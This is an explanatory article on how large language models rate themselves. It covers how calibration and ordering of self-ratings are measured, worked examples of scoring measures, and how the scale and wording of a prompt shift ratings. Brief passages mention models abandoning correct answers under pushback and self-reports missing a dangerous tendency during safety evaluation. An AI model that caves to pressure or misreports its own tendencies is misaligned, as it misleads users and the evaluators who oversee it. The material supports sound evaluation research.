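# How well AI systems rate themselves: calibration and ordering of graded self-assessments

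## What is a graded self-assessment, and when is it a good one?

A graded self-assessment, or self-rating, is a number or grade that an AI system gives for how strongly a property applies to itself, its answers or its behaviour. Most of the research on self-ratings dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can answer questions about themselves in ordinary text, so anyone can ask one for a rating. Researchers do not yet know how closely the ratings match the facts.

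Suppose a model answers a history question and says it is 80% confident in its answer. Another model rates the statement "I tend to refuse ambiguous requests" 4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A third is asked mid-conversation how happy it is from 0 to 9, and answers 6. To check any of these ratings, a researcher needs to compare it with a reference quantity, which is something measured independently of the rating.

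For stated confidence, the reference quantity is the share of answers that are correct. A single answer can't test a rating of 80%, because the rating is compatible with both a right and a wrong answer, so the researcher has to collect many answers that the model rated at 80% and count the correct ones. For the statement about refusals, the researcher can count refusals or ask people how guarded the model's replies seem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used human judgments. He gave 25 models a questionnaire about their habits, including caution and refusal, and had 151 people judge samples of the models' writing. A rating of happiness can't be checked by counting. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight models to "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9" and compared the answers with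 a probe, a simple function fitted to a network's internal activity to estimate how strongly a concept is present.

These yardsticks vary a lot in quality. A history question has an answer key, but Contreras's human raters agreed only modestly about individual replies, and Martorell and Bianchi concede that their probes may detect the mood a text expresses rather than any state of the model behind it. If a model's rating of its happiness disagrees with the probe, either could be wrong.

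Researchers have studied self-ratings of five kinds of property:

| What the model rates | Example of a self-rating | Reference quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness or quality of its answers | "80% sure" | Share of such answers that are correct |
| Its character | 4 out of 5 for "I tend to refuse ambiguous requests" | Its behaviour, as people judge or count it |
| How often it will do something | "I would give in to pushback 10% of the time" | Count over repeated trials |
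| A tendency that training planted in it | 7 out of 10 for liking risk, after training on risky choices | Strength of the planted tendency |
| An internal state | 6 on a 0 to 9 scale of happiness | Reading of a probe |

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts self-descriptions into those about uncertainty, behaviours, weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) and internal mechanisms.

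### Who asks for self-ratings

The most everyday use of a self-assessment is deciding when a person should step in. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe medical software that flags possible abnormalities in scans for a radiologist. If the software also reports which of its outputs are unreliable, people can focus on checking those. A model can also use its self-assessment to withhold an answer. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a set of hard tasks. Its accuracy was 28% when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 32%, or 39% if it first reflected on how much effort each question would take. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy barely changed under the same treatment, from 52.4% to 53.0%.

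Safety evaluators have a different reason to ask models to rate themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that developers' tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a model will encounter in use, and that long tasks with tools and several parties are expensive to stage. Asking the model what it would do costs almost nothing. Ratings of internal states also appear in welfare assessments, which look into whether a model's own condition might matter morally. Martorell and Bianchi cite assessments in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has models rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale.

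### How a language model comes by an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Given a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers, so a researcher can sample the model by asking the question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

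The reference quantity for many self-ratings comes from sampling. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, sampled five solutions to a small programming problem from Claude Opus 4.7 and found that one of the five called a built-in function from a list they had drawn up, a rate of 0.20. The model had estimated the probability at 0.92. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the rate, but if the true rate were 0.92, a count that low would occur in only about one of every 5,000 sets of five.

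A model learns by adjusting its connection strengths, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm changes the weights to improve performance when the model makes mistakes on its training data, and nobody writes the model's abilities out as instructions. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant with particular manners, skills and limits.

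Developers use two methods in post-training. In fine-tuning on examples, they train the model on questions paired with the answers they want, which makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

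Pretraining and post-training both affect self-ratings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes at the outset that pretraining text includes many people's descriptions of their own minds, so a model can produce a fluent self-description without inspecting itself. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants with the same pretraining but different post-training, meant to avoid refusals, did better. A poor self-rating may therefore reflect habits acquired in post-training as much as a lack of ability.

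### Size and order

A model's self-ratings are calibrated when they match the reference quantity in size, so things it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The ratings are correctly ordered when the things the model rates higher have more of the property being rated.

If a model answers ten questions, gets seven right and rates every answer at 70%, its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help find the three errors. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a similar model, with 90% in place of 70%, to show how little good calibration can mean. If the model instead rates each correct answer at 100% and each wrong one at 99%, a pattern that Servajean and Servajean describe, its ordering is perfect because every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. But its calibration is terrible, because nearly all answers rated at 99% should be right and none of them is.

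The 99% model is easier to repair. Anyone with a record of its past answers can learn to read 99% as "wrong", but a constant 70% gives no way to tell the errors from the correct answers. Psychologists call ordering metacognitive sensitivity, a term that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adopts. Machine-learning papers such as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) call it discrimination.

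Whether a system needs good calibration, good ordering or both depends on how its ratings are used. A hospital that sends a doctor the tenth of findings the system is least certain about needs only good ordering. If it instead sends every finding rated below 90%, it needs good calibration too, because no findings would go to the doctor if the system never gave a rating below 95%.

Ordering comes in two forms. Within-model ordering is how one model ranks different questions, situations or traits of its own. Blandfort and Pawar test this by asking a model how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each subject of a multiple-choice exam, then checking whether it gives in more often in the subjects where its predictions were higher. Between-model ordering is how several models rank on one property, according to their self-reports. Contreras tests whether models that describe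 themselves as guarded also strike human readers as guarded.

Self-assessments can order the subjects within each model correctly but order the models wrongly, or the reverse. Suppose model A gives in to pushback on 50% of law questions and 70% of physics questions but predicts 10% and 20%, while model B gives in on 5% and 15% but predicts 30% and 40%. Both models order their own subjects correctly, but a buyer who used these predictions to find the firmer model would choose A, which gives in far more often. Between-model ordering is also harder to test, because each model provides only one data point. With 25 models, Contreras's correlations for individual traits have a margin of error of roughly ±0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

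### What a 4 stands for

Anybody can check "80% sure" against a count, but "4 out of 5" has no such fixed meaning. On Contreras's scale a 4 means "agree", and a model that refuses 30% of ambiguous requests could agree that it tends to refuse them as reasonably as a model that refuses 90%. The grade can't be well or badly calibrated until someone defines a 4 as, say, a refusal rate between 60% and 80%.

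Some researchers define the rating scale in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). "Likely" covers 0.6 to 0.7, though many people would use the word for something more probable. Because the prompt defines it, a researcher can check whether 60% to 70% of the "Likely" answers are correct. Numbers can need defining too. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the prompt explains that 0 means almost no chance of being correct, 70 means moderate confidence and 100 means total certainty.

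Testing the ordering of grades requires no such convention. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models rate their effort, ability and several other things from 1 to 10 without defining any of them, and tested directly whether the grades separated correct from incorrect answers. Their only adjustment was to reverse the effort scale, since more effort should go with a lower chance of success. To measure calibration, they first had to convert the grades into estimates of success, and a different conversion of the same grades could give a different calibration result.

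A happiness rating from 0 to 9 has the same problem, and the probe's units are also arbitrary, so no probe reading is the correct match for a 6. Martorell and Bianchi can only test whether the rating and the probe reading rise and fall together. Comparing several models on an undefined scale also assumes that they all use it the same way, but one model may give a 4 where another would give a 3.

### Accurate, stable, or drawn from inside

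A rating is accurate if it agrees with its reference quantity in size or order. It is stable if the model gives much the same rating when asked again. Ratings also differ in whether the model draws on its own internal workings to produce them. Each of these properties needs its own test, though it is easy to assume that a rating with one has the others.

Contreras's data show that self-ratings can be stable without being accurate. Each model rated each statement 30 times, always in a fresh conversation, and the scores from one half of the runs correlated with those from the other half at 0.965 or higher. Yet for guardedness, the correlation between the models' self-ratings and the human judgements was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 25 models. A model that repeats a stock answer will get stable scores whether or not the answer is accurate. Some self-descriptions are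 not even stable. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) compared the claims that models made in repeated answers to the same question. The claims varied most when the question led the model to report its own experience, less for unresolvable philosophical questions, and least for questions with a checkable answer. These were claims in running text, not grades, but the results are a reason to distrust any single rating of an internal state.

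Accuracy does not show where a rating came from. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such networks) because it was trained to say so, without examining its own architecture. For a description to count as introspection, he requires that it be accurate and that it depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. He also requires that this influence run inside the network, not through text the model has already written and can read back.

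Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, set a lower bar, counting an accurate report as introspection if the state it describes helped to cause it. In one of their cases, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that an outside evaluator could do the same, whereas introspection would be useful because people would not need one. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognize without watching yourself, while others have to judge from your face or your words. The temperature case lacks this asymmetry, since a different model given the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature just as accurately.

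Researchers usually look for such an asymmetry by changing who answers the question or whom it is about. To see whether a self-rating contains anything about the model itself, Blandfort and Pawar use a generic-agent control, which asks the same question about capable AI systems in general. When models saw the exact test questions, their answers about themselves predicted their own behaviour no better than their answers about AI systems in general did. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found something similar for confidence, where a model's estimates of difficulty were about as informative about another model's performance as about its own.

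For some purposes, the source of a self-rating doesn't matter. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) sets genuine introspection aside and examines only whether self-descriptions are accurate, stable, calibrated and predictive of behaviour. A doctor deciding which scans to recheck can reasonably do the same. A safety evaluator has more reason to care about the source, because a model that answers from general knowledge of AI systems will describe itself as typical, and its self-rating will miss any unusual and dangerous tendency it has.

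## How are calibration and ordering scored?

Researchers score self-ratings with about a dozen measures, and the same ratings can do well on one and badly on another. As an invented example, suppose three models show five behaviours at the same rates over many trials, as given in the table. They differ only in their answers when a researcher asks how often they do each one.

| Behaviour | Measured rate | Model A's rating | Model B's rating | Model C's rating |
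|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a clarifying question | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Apologises | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Gives in to pushback | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Adds a safety warning | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Answers in a bulleted list | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Model A overrates every behaviour, especially the rare ones. Model B's ratings are about the right size, but it reverses the order of the two rarest behaviours and of the two most common ones. Model C gives the same number every time, which happens to be the average of the five rates.

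### Error, bias and rank

The mean absolute error is the average distance between rating and rate. Model A's distances are 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, so its mean absolute error is 0.24. Signed bias is the average of rating minus rate, which is positive when a model overstates and negative when it understates. All of A's errors are overstatements, so its bias is +0.24. B and C have a bias of exactly 0 because their overstatements and understatements cancel out. A bias near zero therefore doesn't mean that the individual ratings are accurate. Blandfort and Pawar use both measures for predictions of behaviour.

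Rank correlations ignore the size of the ratings and use only their order. For Spearman's correlation, a researcher ranks the behaviours once by rating and once by rate, and computes

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of behaviours. Model B puts four behaviours one place too high or too low, so its Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. Five behaviours make ten pairs. B gets eight right and two wrong, which gives 0.6. Both correlations are 1 for A and undefined for C, which has no order at all.

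Blandfort and Pawar mainly use the Pearson correlation, which is highest when the ratings plotted against the rates form a rising straight line. It is 1 for A and 0.85 for B, and they score a constant prediction as 0.

R² around the line "rating = rate" is sensitive to both size and order. It equals

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors of a constant at the average rate).

Perfect ratings get an R² of 1, a constant rating at the average gets 0, and ratings worse than that constant get a negative value. Many statistics programs instead compute R² around the best-fitting straight line, which would give A a perfect 1. Readers therefore need to know which line an R² refers to.

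| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.224 |
| Signed bias | +0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.8 | undefined |
| Kendall correlation | 1 | 0.6 | undefined |
| R² around "rating = rate" | −0.13 | 0.70 | 0 |

Model A orders its behaviours perfectly, yet its absolute error is larger than that of a model whose ratings don't distinguish between its behaviours. Judging the ratings by absolute error alone would discard the most informative set of the three.

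### Repairing ratings after the fact

A's ratings are informative because doubling them and subtracting 0.9 gives the true rates. A rating of 0.50 becomes 0.10, 0.55 becomes 0.20, and so on up to 0.85, which becomes 0.80. Statisticians call this recalibration.

No relabelling that keeps the order can do the same for B, because B rates clarifying questions above apologies and such a relabelling can't reverse them. The best compromise is to give both of these behaviours 0.15 and both of the common ones 0.70. This halves B's mean absolute error to 0.06, but B no longer distinguishes the behaviours within either pair. Isotonic regression, a standard method, gives exactly this solution because it finds the order-preserving relabelling with the smallest squared error. Platt scaling, another common method, fits a smooth S-shaped curve and also keeps the order.

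Histogram binning is less restricted. It groups similar ratings and replaces each one with the rate observed in its group. With a separate group for every rating, it would change B's 0.10 to 0.20 and B's 0.20 to 0.10, which would make B's ratings perfect. But it would appear to fix random numbers just as well. Any recalibration therefore has to be tested on data that wasn't used to fit it, and one that reverses the order needs a lot of data to show that the reversal is real. No method helps C, because recalibrating a constant rating only produces another constant.

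Recalibration also requires a model's self-rating errors to stay the same. If A overrated itself by a different amount in medical conversations than in coding ones, a rule fitted on coding conversations would give wrong rates for medical ones.

### Correct and incorrect answers

The same numbers can illustrate stated confidence, where each answer is either correct or incorrect. Suppose the five rows of the table are school subjects with ten questions each. The models answer 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the ten correctly, or 21 out of 50 in total, and they use their rating for each subject as their stated confidence in every answer in that subject.

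The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

With ten bins, A has an ECE of 0.24 and B has an ECE of 0.12, the same as their mean absolute errors. C's ECE is 0 because all its answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.42. Its mean absolute error is 0.224 because that measure compares C's rating with each row separately, whereas ECE compares only the averages within groups of answers that got similar ratings.

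ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the researcher uses only two bins, below and above 50%, B's ECE falls from 0.12 to 0, because each of its swaps now happens inside a single bin. The number of bins also affects real results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, scored a probe on 842 questions and got an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins but 0.034 with 10. Language models add to the problem by using few distinct numbers. When Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings, which left most bins nearly empty.

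ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. Suppose a fourth model rated the five subjects 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and those were its true chances of answering correctly. With ten questions per subject, its accuracy would still differ from its ratings by chance, and the gaps wouldn't cancel because ECE ignores their direction. This perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.10, only slightly better than B's 0.12.

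Researchers have several ways to deal with the bins:

- *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the same number of answers in each bin and derives the number of bins from the sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers.
- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that takes as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.
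- *V-ECE* (2026) drops the bins, fits a recalibration function and measures how far it moves the ratings.

Bins that each hold the same number of ratings work poorly when a model gives one rating most of the time, because identical ratings must then be split across bins. The safest practice may be to compute ECE with several kinds and numbers of bins and see whether the conclusion holds, as *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does.

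#### The Brier score

The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate, so developers also use it as a reward in training (covered in a later section).

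Ghosh and colleagues use a split of the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute the parts, the researcher groups answers with the same rating. The calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's rating and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is large when the ratings separate accurate groups from inaccurate ones. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.42 × 0.58, and doesn't depend on the ratings.

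| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.252 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.198 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

C's perfect calibration does little for its score because C has no resolution. A and B have the same resolution even though B gets the order partly wrong, because resolution depends only on whether different ratings go with different accuracies. A model that ranked its subjects exactly backwards would also have the same resolution. Resolution therefore measures how much information the ratings contain, but some of that information may be usable only after the ratings are relabelled in a different order.

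Ghosh and colleagues show how much the split can matter. Small Qwen2.5 models had answered 28% of the study's 842 questions correctly. The study compared two estimates of confidence, the model's stated confidence after recalibration and the agreement among ten sampled answers. With ten bins, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The recalibrated confidence mostly stayed close to the overall accuracy, as model C's did.

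#### AUROC

The usual measure of how well confidence orders correct and incorrect answers is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

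The example has 21 correct and 29 incorrect answers, which make 609 pairs. A's AUROC is 0.80, B's is 0.75 and C's is 0.5. A orders the subjects perfectly, but it can't do better than 0.80 because it gives all ten answers in a subject the same rating and every subject contains both correct and incorrect answers. If the subjects had been closer in difficulty, the same perfect order would have given A a lower AUROC. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, note that AUROC ignores the absolute size of the ratings but can still shift with task difficulty. Comparing two models with very different accuracy therefore needs care.

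Psychologists try to correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. In Dai and Wang's version, the researcher picks a threshold, such as 90% confidence, and finds the share of correct answers and the share of incorrect answers that fall above it. The researcher then converts each share to a position on the bell curve, and meta-d′ is the distance between the two positions. If 84% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones are above the threshold, meta-d′ is about 1. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, a matching measure of performance on the task, gives a ratio that is 1 when the confidence ratings use all the available information. With the usual scale from 0 to 100, the ratio ranged from 0.62 for the weakest of Dai and Wang's six models to 0.92 for GPT-5.2.

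A user who lets a model decline questions may care more about how many of the answers it does give are wrong. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measures this with AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. The researcher calculates the error rate for the most confident answer, then for the two most confident, and so on until all the answers are included, and averages these rates. Like AUROC, AURC uses only the order of the confidence ratings, not their values, but a more accurate model gets a lower (better) AURC even if its confidence is no more informative.

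Researchers can also measure ordering without asking models for numbers. Steyvers and colleagues showed models two questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. Among pairs where the model got exactly one question right, the proportion in which it had picked that question is a direct counterpart of AUROC. A model's choices may not fit a single ranking, and a later section covers how to test whether they do.

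Calibration can get worse while ordering improves. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence and tested it on questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 (better ordering), but its ECE also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18 (worse calibration). Reporting only one of these numbers would have been misleading about the training's effect.

Many developers report neither calibration nor ordering. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They want every benchmark score to come with a calibration score, and consider ranking measures such as AUROC less useful for deployment. Their preference for calibration seems right for someone who reads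 "80% sure" and has to decide whether to believe it, but wrong for a company with thousands of past answers on record, because the company can use those answers to recalibrate a model like A but not one like C.

### Scores with no fixed range

Some measures of uncertainty aren't probabilities. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how widely several sampled answers to a question spread across groups with different meanings. It is 0 when all answers agree and has no upper limit. A semantic entropy of 3 can't be read as a percentage of correct answers, so ECE doesn't apply. Ratings such as "4 out of 5" have much the same problem.

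Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed rank-calibration for such scores. It requires only that quality fall, on average, as uncertainty rises. If an answer's uncertainty is among the lowest 10%, the expected quality at that level of uncertainty should be among the highest 10%. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between these two percentiles. To estimate it, they sort the answers by uncertainty into bins of equal size, rank the bins by uncertainty and by average quality, and compare the two rankings.

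In the running example, with one bin per subject, A's rank-calibration error is 0. B has four of its five subjects one place out of order. Each bin is compared with four others, so one place is a gap of 0.25, and the average gap over the five subjects is 0.2. A score that varies continuously but contains no information gets 0.5. C also gets 0 under the literal definition, because a constant score never puts subjects in the wrong order, so a low rank-calibration error means little unless the score varies.

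Huang and colleagues prove that the difference between A and B holds in general. When answers are either correct or incorrect, a score is rank-calibrated exactly when some relabelling that strictly keeps or strictly reverses the order turns it into a perfectly calibrated probability. They also show that rank-calibration error and ECE can take almost any combination of values, so neither can replace the other. They recommend histogram binning to improve rank-calibration, because Platt scaling and isotonic regression keep the order of the scores. In their most striking test, on trivia questions, binning cut the rank-calibration error of GPT-3.5's semantic entropy from 0.234 to 0.058.

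Rank-calibration has a further advantage when quality comes in degrees, as it does for summaries or long answers. AUROC needs a cut-off that turns a quality score into "correct" or "incorrect", and there is often no good reason to prefer one cut-off to another. Huang and colleagues compared several uncertainty measures for GPT-3.5, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer. Judged by AUROC, a measure based on how improbable the model's answer was under its own probabilities looked worse than the others when the cut-off was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8. The rank-calibration error uses the quality scores directly, so it needs no cut-off.

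### Skill over a baseline

A high raw score can be easy to get. Zeng and colleagues describe a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases when they edit the question. If it always predicts "no change", it's right 95% of the time without distinguishing the cases where its answer changes from those where it doesn't.

They therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the model's overall behaviour. For yes-or-no questions, the dummy always gives the most common answer. For rates, it always gives the model's average rate, as model C does. They call the difference "skill".

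Zeng and colleagues score a predicted rate as 1 − (rating − rate)². On the five behaviours, A scores 0.926, B 0.980 and C 0.934, which makes all three look excellent. Subtracting the dummy's score of 0.934 gives each model's skill: −0.008 for A, +0.046 for B and 0 for C. Perfect ratings would score 1, so the highest possible skill is only +0.066. Dividing a model's skill by that maximum gives R² around the line "rating = rate", so skill and R² differ only in scale.

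Skill at predicting rates between 0 and 1 can never exceed 0.25, but skill on a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers can reach 0.5, so an average over both kinds of task gives more weight to the yes-or-no questions. A model can also have negative skill and still predict some of the differences between its behaviours, because the dummy uses the model's true average, which the model isn't given. Model A predicts these differences better than B does, but its skill is slightly negative because its estimate of how common the behaviours are overall is wrong.

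### The noise ceiling

The example so far assumes the measured rates are exact, but they come from a limited number of trials. If each rate comes from ten trials, the model asked a clarifying question once and apologised twice. A difference of one trial is no real evidence that it apologises more often, so B may have been right to rate these behaviours in the opposite order.

Noise in the measured rates limits how high any correlation can go, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. Suppose the rates in the table are the true ones and a model reports them exactly. If a researcher measures each behaviour in ten new trials, the correlation between the model's ratings and the new measurements will be around 0.9. With three trials each, it will be below 0.8. The ceiling drops quickly as the true rates get closer together. If they were 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, ten trials each would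 give a ceiling of roughly 0.3, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model had hardly any self-knowledge even though its ratings were exactly right.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulation. They use each measured rate and its number of trials to simulate the whole measurement twice, then correlate the two results. The average correlation over 300 such pairs is the measurement's reliability. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, because reliability compares two noisy measurements, while the ceiling compares one noisy measurement with a perfect prediction. They then divide a model's correlation by the ceiling. For example, a reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8, so a correlation of 0.4 counts as half of what was possible.

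They excluded combinations of model and test with a reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71. This removed six combinations, and they removed another nine because the model never showed the behaviour, which leaves no order to predict. Their estimate of the ceiling is probably too high, because the simulation starts from the measured rates, and these include some noise that makes the behaviours look more different from one another than they are. Dividing by a ceiling that is too high makes self-ratings look slightly worse than they should.

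The ceiling corrects only for noise in the rates. With few behaviours, a model can also get a good order by luck. Of the 120 ways to rank five behaviours, eight give a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more, so a model that ranked them at random would match or beat B about 7% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar use between 7 and 33 conditions in each test and base their conclusions on averages over many models and tests.

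### Which measure answers which question

A study needs at least one measure of size and one of order to tell A and C apart, because they fail in opposite ways. Beyond that, the choice of measures depends on the research question.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How far off is a typical rating? | Mean absolute error |
| Does the model overstate or understate overall? | Signed bias |
| Does it know which of its behaviours are more common? | Spearman or Kendall correlation |
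| Is it right 70% of the time when it says 70%? | ECE, with more than one choice of bins |
| How good are its stated probabilities, taking calibration and resolution together? | Brier score |
| Is it more confident when it is right than when it is wrong? | AUROC, or the meta-d′ ratio if tasks differ in difficulty |
| How many errors remain if it answers only when it is confident? | AURC |
| Could an order-preserving relabelling make the score calibrated? | Rank-calibration error |
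| Do its ratings beat a constant set at its own average? | Skill, or R² around "rating = rate" |
| Could a low correlation be due to noisy measurement? | Noise ceiling |

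## How much does the rating depend on how the question is asked?

The scale, the wording and the question's place in the conversation can each change a model's rating, sometimes by more than the differences between models that researchers want to measure. Many of the tests below concern questionnaires or stated confidence. A few concern role-play or ratings of other systems' texts, which are weaker evidence about self-ratings.

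### Numbers or words

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, compared numerical and verbal confidence ratings in machine translation. Two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, had translated English texts into five languages, and human annotators had marked the errors. The researchers asked each model for its confidence in every word, once as a number from 0 to 1 and once as one of six phrases from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They converted the phrases to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. They didn't tell the models that the translations were their own.

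Phrases gave much better calibration, with ECE falling from 0.26 to 0.12 for Aya23 and from 0.24 to 0.09 for Llama3-70B. But they were no better overall at identifying which words were wrong. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching errors and penalises false alarms, Aya23 dropped from 0.13 to 0.10 and Llama3-70B rose from 0.16 to 0.17. The calibration gain also depends on the numbers chosen for the six phrases, as it does whenever grades are converted to numbers.

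The models hardly used the finer distinctions that numbers allow. Every number they gave was a multiple of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's were multiples of 0.2, so Aya23 was in effect using a six-point scale.

### The length and range of the scale

Dai and Wang found that the three most common numbers make up most answers on the usual scale from 0 to 100. They also tested shorter scales. For all seven models, confidence separated correct from incorrect answers best on a scale from 0 to 20 and worst on one from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ ratio was 0.95 on the 0 to 20 scale and 0.92 on the 0 to 100 scale, while LLaMA-4-Maverick's was 0.89 and 0.82. The size of the effect is a little uncertain because this measure uses a cut-off near the top of the scale, and only the highest grade on the 0 to 5 scale lies above it. But ECE, which has no such cut-off, was also lowest on the 0 to 20 scale for all six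 models for which they report it. Questionnaire researchers recommend scales of only five to seven points for people.

The models adapt little when the bottom of the scale moves. When 60 meant "no confidence at all" and 100 meant "absolute certainty", their answers stayed near the top instead of spreading over that range, as they should have. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covered 3.1% of the range, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ ratio fell to 0.69.

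On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of the ratings were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are. Up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the scale. Dai and Wang suspect that models give round numbers so often because these are common in their training text. The number a model gives most often is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. On the usual scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 for 68% of questions, but it answered only 79% of those questions correctly.

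### Ties and repeated runs

When ratings bunch together, they produce ties, which don't show which of two answers is better. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how common ties are when models rate other systems' texts. Like self-rating, this requires turning an impression into a grade. Twelve models rated pairs of responses, one response at a time, and the researchers checked whether the better response in each pair got the higher grade. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama3 70B gave both responses the same grade in about 42% of pairs. A scale from 1 to 10 reduced this to 27%. Even on the wider scale, some models gave the worse responses an average grade of 7 to 8.

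Ratings also changed from run to run. Girrbach and colleagues collected ten ratings of each response at a temperature of 0.7. In the most consistent models, 70 to 80% of ratings matched the most common rating for that response, compared with 40 to 50% in the least consistent.

Questionnaire scores often look steadier than this, as Contreras's did. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a questionnaire 50 times, and 30% of question-condition combinations got the same score every time. *Stable Personas* (2026) attributes only 6.8% of the variation in self-reported ADHD symptoms to differences between conversations under identical conditions. But that study assigned the models personas with mild to severe symptoms, which greatly increased the total variation and made the differences between conversations look small by comparison. Without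 a persona, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.45 on a 36-point scale, higher than within any persona.

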